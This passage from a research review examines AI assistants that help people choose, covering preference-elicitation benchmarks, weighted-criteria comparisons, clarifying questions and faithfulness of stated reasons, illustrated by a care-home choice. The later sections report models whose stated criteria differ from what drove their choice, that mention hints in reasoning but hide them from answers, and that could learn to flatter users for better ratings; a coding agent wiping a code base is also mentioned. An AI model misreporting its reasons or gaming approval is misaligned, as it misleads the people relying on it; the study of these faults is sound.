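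To check this, they asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and asked them about each of ten features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. When people asked for examples, they could then state a preference 85% of the time, and when they asked for an explanation, 75% of the time. Which features needed examples or an explanation varied from person to person, so an assistant can't sort the features in advance. The experiment doesn't show whether these new preferences would last, or whether a differently worded explanation would have produced the same ones.

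Their benchmark, CoShop, tests whether assistants provide this help. A language model plays a shopper whose hidden target is a real customer's last purchase or last well-rated film or book. At first the shopper knows only a few of the target's features. The assistant has five turns to talk to the shopper, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper, using only the preferences formed so far, picks the target.

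None of the five models Saracay and colleagues tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any domain (fashion, films or books). Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start but only 27.6% in the full test, so searching was not the main problem. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

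The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something already clear. The examples often repeated the features the shopper had mentioned, like an assistant describing each home to the daughter as "close to you" and leaving out everything she hadn't thought to ask about.

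The shopper's lack of knowledge also affected the final choice. In fashion, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. A user could likewise miss the best home on a list because they don't recognise it as the best.

When Saracay and colleagues replaced the assistant's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving assistants the shopper's past ratings hardly helped. Real users would probably gain less from complete descriptions, because the simulated shopper forms a preference whenever the assistant mentions a feature in the right way, and never gets tired or forgets. Real people given dozens of features per item would be prone to choice overload.

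Another limitation is that the benchmark fixes the right preferences from the beginning, and the assistant only has to uncover them. It therefore can't detect an assistant that talks someone into wanting a worse product. *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark, includes preferences that form only when an agent brings something up, such as a runner who first hears of carbon-fibre plates from the agent and then wants them. A shop's own assistant would have a commercial incentive to mention the plates.

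### Criteria from other people's reviews

Reviews can reveal criteria that neither the user nor the model would have listed. In one trial of *CritLens*, a procurement executive who had advised on its design used it to choose printers for a remote team. The language model's first set of criteria covered 59.1% of the review excerpts. Among the rest, the executive found a cluster of 158, mostly about clogged or broken printheads, and added printhead reliability as a criterion. This moved the second-ranked printer into first place.

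After 13 rounds of changes, the criteria covered 68.3% of the excerpts and the top three printers no longer changed. In a second trial, with Paris hotels, the tool revealed the opposite fault, because no review mentioned four of the model's criteria, including meeting facilities. The user deleted all four, which may have been hasty, since a team on a business trip may need a meeting room even if guests don't write about them.

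Eight students tried the tool for about 20 minutes after a lesson and a guided task. On average, they rated it 4.13 out of 5 for helping them identify criteria and 4.75 for one aspect of adjusting the weights. No one used a different tool for comparison, and the researchers didn't check whether the tool helped anyone choose a better printer or hotel. One student thought an ordinary chatbot conversation would be more efficient for small purchases.

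A separate test showed that a model's weights can be unreliable because the comparisons behind them contradict each other. For example, a model might judge nearness twice as important as staffing and staffing twice as important as cost, which implies that nearness matters four times as much as cost, but then judge nearness and cost equally important. Only 67 of 117 sets of comparisons from GPT-5.2 passed the usual consistency check. An automatic repair brought all the sets within the check's limit, but the resulting weights may still not match the user's priorities.

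### Better reasons for a decision

In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) have a language model lay out nearly the whole path to a decision in steps the user can edit. The model states the goal, the questions and its assumptions, then compares the options in a table with adjustable weights. Each claim has links to passages in a source document that support or contradict it. If the document contradicts an assumption, the program leaves that assumption out of the next steps by default.

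The paper's fictional user, Marcus, is a student choosing a career with the help of a 290-page report on the future of jobs. The program switches off an assumption about how quickly he can learn technical skills because the report weakly contradicts it. Marcus turns it back on because it concerns his own situation, which the report doesn't cover. He can do this only because the program shows him the assumption.

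Thirteen people each made two document-based decisions, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote down their reasons. Raters who didn't know which tool was used judged the reasons written with Criticality to be better. Criticality also let participants correct the model's reasoning along the way, and they often preferred it for this. In the paper's illustration, ChatGPT 5 Pro worked for about five minutes before it produced a long answer that the user could do little to change.

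Well-argued reasons are some evidence of a good decision, but people can argue well for the wrong career. Criticality also drafts a summary with the trade-offs and evidence, which may have helped participants write a better rationale whatever they chose. It combines an editable plan, evidence links, quality ratings and a table, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these helped, and the links may have helped more than the alternatives.

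Before building the program, Chang and colleagues showed early designs to five professionals. Four wanted concrete suggestions, one preferred questions that made them think, and none liked provocations, which they found confrontational. The preference for suggestions is a problem for designers who want people to reflect, because suggestions are the easiest kind of feedback to accept without thinking.

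### Withholding the recommendation

Researchers were already trying to stop people from accepting a computer's advice too readily before most people had used a language model. One approach, cognitive forcing, makes users think before the advice can influence them. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions. The system may show its recommendation only when the user asks for it, after a 30-second wait, or after the user has made a first decision. It may also give only the explanation, without the recommendation.

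Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021. People relied less on wrong advice than with ordinary explanations, but they rated the designs worse and trusted them less. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that participants' decisions in that study were no better overall. One possible reason is that people who resist bad advice tend to resist some good advice too. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI system's advice made less use of it, although the system was more accurate than they were.

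Explanations seem to have improved understanding more when they came without a recommendation. According to Kornowicz, Gajos and Mamykina found in 2022 that people who received only the explanation made better decisions and learned more. They presumably had to work out the conclusion themselves.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) took this further by proposing "evaluative AI", in which the system may rule out unlikely options but doesn't have to recommend one. The user picks an option to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against it. This resembles QOC, but the evidence usually concerns which answer is true rather than which option suits the user.

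Le and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to judge whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. They measured each piece of evidence by how much more common it is under one answer than under the others:

Weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the answer is right / probability of the evidence if it is wrong).

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses, 30% of medium-priced ones and 10% of low-priced ones are very well built, and that each price range contains the same number of houses. For "high", 60% is three times the average of the other two percentages (20%), and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. The same calculation gives about −0.2 for "medium" and −1.5 for "low". Good construction is therefore evidence for a high price, strong evidence against a low one and weak evidence against a medium one. A system that explains only its own recommendation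 would show just one of these numbers.

One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw only that evidence. A third group saw the evidence for all three price ranges and no prediction. This group made the most accurate judgements and relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, though it also missed slightly more correct ones. According to Kornowicz, it didn't take longer to decide.

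In a later test by Kornowicz, by contrast, people who could view arguments for and against an answer did not make significantly better estimates, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. They received £3, plus up to £6 for accuracy. Five groups had different kinds of help or none. The evaluative group had to press one button to see the arguments for a high income and another to see those against.

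The buttons may explain the difference, because Le's participants saw the evidence from the start. But Kornowicz's participants also had a different task, with 20 characteristics to consider instead of six. If the buttons were the cause, finding Home B will do little good when the assistant hides it behind a link marked "other options".

A newer approach has the system examine users' reasoning instead of giving them a case to judge. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a model that looked for flaws in people's arguments about house prices by working out how changes to the facts would affect the answer. People relied less on wrong advice than with conventional decision support, but found the task more demanding. People very familiar with AI were among those it could help most.

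### Short lists with a guarantee

When a question has a right answer, a statistical method called conformal prediction can determine how many options to show. Suppose a model has to name the tree in a photograph. Its developers first test it on 99 photographs of known trees and record the probability it gives to the correct name each time. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 0.15. For each new photograph, the system then lists every name to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

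If a new photograph comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The correct name therefore has at least a 90% chance of being on the list. If the model gives 0.55 to oak, 0.30 to beech and 0.10 to elm, the list contains oak and beech. If it gives 0.95 to oak, the list contains only oak. The length of the list shows the user how unsure the model is, which a list always three names long would not do.

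According to Kornowicz, Cresswell and colleagues found in 2024 that sets of likely answers chosen in this way helped people classify images more accurately. However, the 90% is an average over many photographs, so the chance may be much lower for a rare tree. The guarantee also fails if the new photographs differ from the old ones, for example by showing trees in winter.

An assistant can't guarantee that a list contains the best care home, because it has no records of earlier families for whom the best home is known. Without those records, a claim to be 90% sure would be uncalibrated. The assistant could use the method for smaller questions whose answers someone can check, such as which of several homes called The Laurels the daughter means.

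### Feeling in control

In *Empowering Users Through Conversational Explanations*, Shin and Ranjan (2026) studied users' feelings directly, using an assistant that recommends music. They varied whether it offered one recommendation or several, and how it described them. A description could give only the type of music and the platform, name the track, compare it with what other people nearby were playing, or suggest a mood such as "cozy coffee music".

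According to OwnYourAI's summary of the same paper, several options made people feel more competent when the descriptions compared the tracks or suggested a mood. When the descriptions gave only the type of music and the platform, several options were not enough and risked becoming a burden. This supports giving reasons along with alternatives. But a phrase about coffee gives little information about the music, and people can feel competent to choose without knowing more. The paragraph about Home A's garden and friendly staff might have the same effect on the daughter.

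More explanation doesn't always make people feel more in control. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organisational decisions with an AI recommendation that came with either a detailed rationale or a minimal one. Those who read the detailed version felt slightly less autonomous on average (3.73 compared with 3.84), though the effect reversed among students who scored high on openness to experience. A long argument for a single answer may feel like pressure, but the experiment did not test whether showing a second option would reduce that pressure.

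*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares two assistants for investment decisions. RecommendAI suggests what to do, while ExtendAI comments on the user's written reasoning. Some participants disliked being given specific recommendations straight away because they felt left out of the decision. One said they gave the assistant more freedom than usual and thought a bit less, but another said RecommendAI had not reduced his own reasoning.

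Users must put in some effort before ExtendAI gives any help, and many will not want to do that for a small purchase. For the choice of a care home, two sentences from the user might be enough. If the daughter wrote that her mother sees the same three friends every week and that she herself could visit only on Sundays, the assistant would have a good reason to search in her mother's town.

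## Training assistants to lay out a choice, and to judge when

Most of the tools described so far add an interface or a set of instructions to an existing model. Developers can also train the model itself to compare options or ask a question without special software. The model then needs to lay out choices well and recognise which ones are worth laying out.

### Fine-tuning on worked comparisons

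Jansen taught the QOC procedure to language models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. A script produced synthetic decision tasks from different fields, each with a question and some background. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then turned each task into a worked example:

1. It identified the options and the criteria.
2. It gave each criterion a weight and scored every option on every criterion.
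3. The weighted sums determined the best option.
4. In a second pass, the model read this analysis and wrote an answer for the user.

Jansen put the analysis in the reasoning block, the text that a model writes before its answer and that users may never read, and put the written answer in the reply. Jansen trained five Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on these examples. Jansen also describes a simpler version that only names the winner and a more elaborate one that adds statistics, such as how much an option's scores vary between criteria, but did not evaluate either.

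The test consisted of 100 decision tasks. Jansen checked the arithmetic, then had another model, Gemini Flash Lite 3.1, judge whether each fine-tuned model's answer was better than the original model's.

| Parameters | Tasks with every sum right | Times the judge preferred the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2 | 98 |
| 2 billion | 15 | 87 |
| 4 billion | 65 | 82 |
| 9 billion | 87 | 79 |
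| 27 billion | 95 | 61 |

The smallest model got almost all its sums wrong, yet the judge nearly always preferred its answers to the original model's. The original was so weak that almost any training might have helped. The small models also learned from a teacher up to 34 times their size, so they might have gained as much by copying its ordinary answers, without any QOC. Jansen did not train a model that way for comparison. The 27-billion-parameter model was its own teacher, so its 61 wins, which are better than chance but far fewer than 98, are the fairest estimate of what QOC adds.

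Wrong sums are also the easiest fault to fix, because an assistant can do the arithmetic with a few lines of ordinary code, though that code can't determine the weights. The test checked whether the totals followed from the weights and scores. No users took part, so none could say whether the criteria were theirs. A model that gave nearness a weight of 0.5 on the daughter's behalf and multiplied correctly would pass, even if she cared far more about staffing.

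The training also teaches a model to reason in QOC, which is different from showing the user the result. The second pass can mention how the other options compared, but Jansen does not report how often the answers included this. The daughter could still receive a single recommendation while the comparison stays in the reasoning block.

### Agents that play the stakeholders

A single model can easily overlook a criterion that matters to other people. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) proposes running QOC with several agents, each playing a different stakeholder. The agents suggest options and criteria separately, and the system merges duplicates. The agents then weight the criteria and score the options, and the system adds up the results.

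For the care home, one agent might play the mother, one the daughter and one the brother who pays half the fee. The mother's agent would probably list "close to her friends", a criterion the original assistant never included. Jansen and Pehlke also suggest looking for criteria on which the agents disagree. If the mother's agent gave that criterion a weight of 0.6 and the daughter's gave it 0.1, the difference would be worth asking the family about. Averaging the two weights to 0.35 would hide the disagreement.

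However, the mother's agent lacks her private knowledge. It can infer that an elderly woman would miss her friends, but not that she fell out with two of them last winter.

Jansen and Pehlke tested the method on 102 investment proposals to a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members had already approved 70 and rejected 32. Agents running on GPT-5 agreed with the members on 53 proposals, whereas a rule that approved everything would have agreed on 70. Jansen and Pehlke put more emphasis on a weighted error score, which counts approving a proposal the members rejected as ten times as bad as the opposite mistake. GPT-5 had the lowest score of the seven models, 76, but a rule that rejected everything would have scored only 70. The results give little reason to think that the agents weighed the proposals as the members did, although the members may have voted badly too.

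*QOC DAO* (2025) describes a three-step development that ends by removing people from the decision. In the last step, the agents score the proposal on weighted criteria and the organisation accepts the total as final, though it still gets a detailed report on each vote. Rittel wanted issues and arguments recorded so that the people affected could take part in the argument, but here they can only read about it afterwards.

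### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule turns the Model Spec's trade-off between wrong assumptions and needless questions into arithmetic. The assistant should ask when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

Suppose an assistant is writing a program, and there is a 30% chance that it has misunderstood how the user wants to store the data. If it has, she will discover the mistake later and lose 20 minutes to rework. She would lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average if the assistant guessed, so it should ask if the question takes her one minute to read and answer. If the chance is only 3%, she would lose 0.6 minutes on average, and the assistant should carry on without asking. The break-even point is 5%, because 0.05 × 20 = 1.

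The rule assumes that the answer removes the risk completely. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version from decision theory:

Value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now.

The assistant asks the question with the highest value, as long as that value outweighs the burden of asking it. In the example, acting now loses six minutes on average and acting after the answer loses none, so the question is worth six minutes.

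The general version also assigns no value to questions that would reduce the assistant's uncertainty without changing its recommendation. For example, if the mother needs nursing care and only Home B provides it, the assistant will recommend Home B whether the family prefers a home near the daughter or near the friends.

In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, a language model estimated the probabilities, generated the possible answers and did this calculation before each turn. The reward for a correct medical diagnosis was ten times that for correctly guessing an animal, while the penalty for asking a question was the same in both tasks. In the medical task, the model kept asking questions for several rounds after a method based on a fixed level of confidence had stopped. Across all tasks, the calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The users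 were simulated, so the researchers set the penalty for a question themselves.

An assistant can sometimes learn as much by acting as by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method asked fewer questions, because a correction provided the same information as an answer to a question. The other methods tested did not adapt. On a set of cooking tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, while a model trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

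They also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve an answer based on their first interpretation. Developers therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will help a model detect more of its own unstated choices.

The argument for acting first depends on the user noticing the assistant's mistake. The simulated user had definite preferences and objected whenever an answer didn't meet them. But the daughter can't correct the fifteen-minute limit if the reply doesn't mention it.

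If the assistant discloses its assumption in one sentence, the user can correct it, and this can take less time than a question. In the programming example, suppose the sentence takes six seconds to read and correcting the assumption straight away takes two minutes. Disclosure then takes 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7 minutes on average, less than the one-minute question. But if the user overlooks the sentence half the time and loses the full 20 minutes each time, the average rises to 0.1 + 0.3 × 11 = 3.4 minutes, and the assistant should ask.

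### Where the arithmetic falls short

All of this depends on the assistant accurately estimating how likely it is to be wrong. If it puts the chance at 3% when it is really 30%, it skips a one-minute question and the user loses six minutes on average. Dong and colleagues found that models estimated their chances reasonably well when guessing animals but less well in medical diagnosis, where mistakes carried the largest penalty. Their method also did badly when the penalty for asking a question was very high. In one version of the guessing tasks, it scored −0.96 when a policy of never asking scored 0, so it had evidently overestimated how much its questions would help.

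The care-home assistant never considered that "near" might mean near the mother's friends, so it had no probability to put into the formula, which is worse than having a poor estimate. A rule for deciding whether to ask a question can't help if the assistant hasn't thought of the question.

Interruptions also add up. Suppose a programming task involves 40 choices, and guessing would waste an average of two minutes on each. Under the rule, the assistant would ask a one-minute question about each choice. By the thirtieth, the user may be clicking "yes" without reading, as one of Aporia's programmers admitted doing, and the answers are no longer worth much. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally disruptive and describe this as a first approximation. Disruption also depends on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research finding that the timing of an interruption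 affects how well people do a task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. An assistant could collect its questions and ask them together before the user starts concentrating on something else.

However, judging questions one at a time can make a useful one look worthless. Asking whether the mother has friends in the town may not change the recommendation, but it leads to asking how often she sees them, which may change it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method evaluates questions only one step ahead.

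For an action that nobody can undo, the rule may depend on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. Suppose that deleting the wrong files would destroy 1,000 hours of work, and that asking first takes a minute. If the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000, the expected loss is an hour and the assistant should ask. If it is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 36 seconds and asking would take more time than it saves. A language model is unlikely to know which probability is right, so requiring confirmation before any irreversible action is safer than calculating. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which a coding agent wiped a company's code base.

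The formula also adds up burdens regardless of who bears them. The daughter spends the minute answering the question, but if the assistant guesses wrong, her mother has to live in the home.

Finally, under the rule, a question is worth asking only for the information it brings. If the assistant could predict with 99% accuracy which home the daughter would choose, it would nearly always go ahead without asking. She might still want to decide for herself, and the philosophical arguments for showing her the choice don't depend on the assistant predicting badly. If the choice is hard in Villiger's sense, she has no settled preference to predict. It would be arbitrary to add a few minutes to the formula to account for the value of deciding. A developer could instead exempt some kinds of choice from the calculation, such as where a person lives, and let users say which others they want to make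 themselves. Dong and colleagues add that users should always be able to decline a question.

### Rewarding questions for what they find out

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. The model tries many conversations, and training makes the behaviour in the more successful ones more likely. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, defined success as recovering what the user had left out.

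They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. For each one, a language model split the description into at least 20 details, hid between one and 15 of them, and wrote the rest up as a natural request for a picture. Another model played the user. It knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. After one question for each hidden detail, the assistant wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge model checked which of the hidden details it contained. The reward was

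number of hidden details recovered / number of hidden details.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It attempted each request 32 times, and training compared each attempt's score with the group average. If one attempt recovered six of ten details and the average was four, it scored 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 above average, and training made its questions more likely. Details that any attempt could guess from the request earned little credit, because they raised the average along with the individual scores.

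Training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2%, with the same number of questions. The improvement came from better questions, since the trained model did no better than the untrained one when both had to write the description without asking anything (13.6% against 14.8%).

Unlike most work of this kind, the project also tested the result on people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants each completed six rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, described it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then drew a picture from the assistant's description.

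| Average per round | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 2.81 | 4.90 |
| Time | 440 seconds | 534 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 267 | 195 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0160 | 0.0085 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more words. The pictures also came closer to the photograph. The last row shows the gain in similarity over a picture made from the participant's first description, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both gains were small, but the trained assistant's was nearly twice as large.

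This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. It is weaker evidence about choosing a care home, because participants could look at the photograph whenever they were unsure, and the daughter has no picture of the right home to consult. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may be uncertain or change during a conversation, and that the study's measures don't establish whether users were more satisfied.

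The model also learned what to ask better than it learned when to stop asking. Training fixed the number of questions in advance and the reward did not penalize them, so the model was not trained to weigh a question against the user's time. When researchers let it decide how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early, and the trained versions recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail.

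Other projects have trained this judgement more directly, on narrower problems. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an assistant had to work out which object a user meant. Before training, it did no better than a version that never asked, and most of its questions were offers to do something else, such as adding an item to the cart. A trained version asked in every ambiguous case and in no unambiguous one, and it asked the right number of questions in 98% of cases. This shows that models can learn when to ask if someone can label the training examples as ambiguous or not. Most requests have no such labels, and people might disagree about whether "Which care home?" was ambiguous.

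*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids the labels by using decisions that an optimisation program can solve. The program calculates how much worse the plan could be if the assistant never learned a particular fact, and that loss measures the value of asking. Some of the hidden facts make no difference to the plan, so the test can detect an assistant that asks about everything. The method needs a problem with a known measure of success, which Rittel and Webber thought wicked problems lacked.

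A question helps only if the user can answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask questions before a coding agent started work. The model's reward gave equal weight to whether its questions asked for something new, differed from one another and from stock questions, could be answered by the user, and concerned the kinds of information that most often decided whether a task succeeded. Asking for an error message, for example, counted for more than asking for a link to outside documentation.

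The agent asked an average of 3.0 questions and solved 36.8% of 250 incomplete tasks. GPT-5 asked 5.1 and solved 35.6%, or three fewer tasks. Without questions the agent solved 22.4%, and with the complete instructions it solved 41.6%. The "users" in this test were again a language model, which looked up the answers in the complete instructions. When the researchers stopped rewarding the agent for asking questions that users could answer, it solved only 24.4%. A programmer can copy an error message but may not know the order in which the program's internal parts run. Likewise, the daughter can say whether her mother gets out of bed alone, but not how many carers a home needs at night.

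### What a satisfied user teaches the model

Rewards like these are laborious to build, and a company with millions of users can more easily ask people whether they liked the conversation. But the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that training on these ratings would reward the assistant for asking questions, whether the questions improved the answer or only made people check it less.

The model could do this without intending to deceive. Suppose it sometimes asks the daughter whether she would like a home with a garden, then recommends one with "the garden you wanted". At other times it asks about her budget and has to tell her that nothing suitable is available at that price. The first conversation will probably get the better rating, and after enough such ratings the model will ask about gardens more often.

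Training on a machine's approval can cause similar problems. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards clarifying questions according to a judge model's rating of their quality. Such a judge can recognise a clear and sensible question but may not be able to predict whether the answer will matter. In Jansen's experiment, a judge model preferred answers with sums that were almost all wrong, so training on its preferences would not have taught a model to add correctly.

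It is safer to reward what a question achieves. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question if it elicits information that the assistant did not already have. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures how much more likely the right answer becomes once the user has replied. A separate model measures this and doesn't change during training, so the assistant can't raise its score by shifting the standard. However, an assistant that never asks anything in training gets no such reward and so has nothing to learn from.

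None of these rewards measures whether people still check the answer. An assistant could recover every hidden detail, score well with its judge, and leave its users less careful than before. Simulated users won't reveal this, because they don't become less careful when an assistant seems to understand them. A developer would have to plant errors in some answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, and count how many of the errors real people catch with and without the questions. That is too slow to do after every training step, but feasible before a release.

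### Whether the stated criteria produced the choice

A model trained to give its criteria may name ones that had little effect on its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with thousands of small decisions. In one set, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. It also named the attribute that had mattered most in its choice.

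The researchers then estimated each attribute's weight from the choices alone. For each attribute, they multiplied this weight by the difference between the two options. They treated the attribute with the largest product in favour of the predicted choice as that choice's apparent driver. Across four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, the weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute the models named matched the apparent driver only 61.0% of the time.

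Some of the mismatches are harmless. When two attributes counted almost equally, it hardly matters which one the model named, and mismatches were much rarer when one clearly dominated. But the researchers also took 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the apparent driver, and tested the effect of removing each. Removing the apparent driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute, so in these cases the model's behaviour was a better guide to its priorities than its explanation was.

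In the daughter's case, the assistant might say it chose Home A for its staffing when it chose it mainly for being close. She might then take the trouble to check the staffing, find that Home B's is better, and be puzzled when the assistant recommends Home A again.

Training can make such reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height and natural light of a flat. The training data included examples of the choices but not the weights. When the models were asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, their answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they actually used, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same models without this training showed almost no correlation,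 so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75. For choices in which the models used their own weights instead of ones the researchers had taught them, it rose from between 0.40 and 0.46 to about 0.7. The best figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. These results are encouraging, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves room for large errors on individual weights. In the care-home example, the recommendation changed when the weight of nearness crossed one third. If an assistant reported a weight of 0.4 but acted on 0.25, it would mislead the daughter into thinking it had used a weight above that threshold.

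A model may mention what influenced it in its reasoning but not in its reply. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models received hints about the answer to a question. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers, and two other models showed nearly the same pattern. This is a problem for Jansen's design, which puts the comparison in the reasoning block and lets the model decide what to tell the user. If an advertisement had influenced the assistant to choose Home A, the assistant might mention the advertisement in its reasoning but only the friendly staff in its reply.

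Rewarding correct results doesn't solve this and may make it worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that training on correctness alone made models' reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful while their accuracy stayed the same. It also cites evidence that models can settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. A developer who wants an assistant to report its criteria honestly therefore has to train and test for that separately.

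Even if ordinary code added up the scores in a QOC table to determine the winner, a model that already favoured Home A could give it higher scores. Jansen and Pehlke concede that their method shows the steps of the procedure, but the reasoning behind each score stays hidden inside the model.

Unfaithful criteria can still be useful. If Home A is in fact ten minutes away and has fewer permanent carers, the daughter can weigh those facts even if they weren't the assistant's reasons. Faithfulness matters more when she can't check the facts herself, when someone may have paid to influence the recommendation, or when she is about to let the assistant make the next decision alone. A developer can test faithfulness as Freedman and Toni did, by hiding one criterion at a time over thousands of choices. The daughter can try a rough version by starting a new conversation, leaving out the staffing, and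 asking the assistant to choose again. If the answer is the same, staffing probably wasn't the deciding reason.
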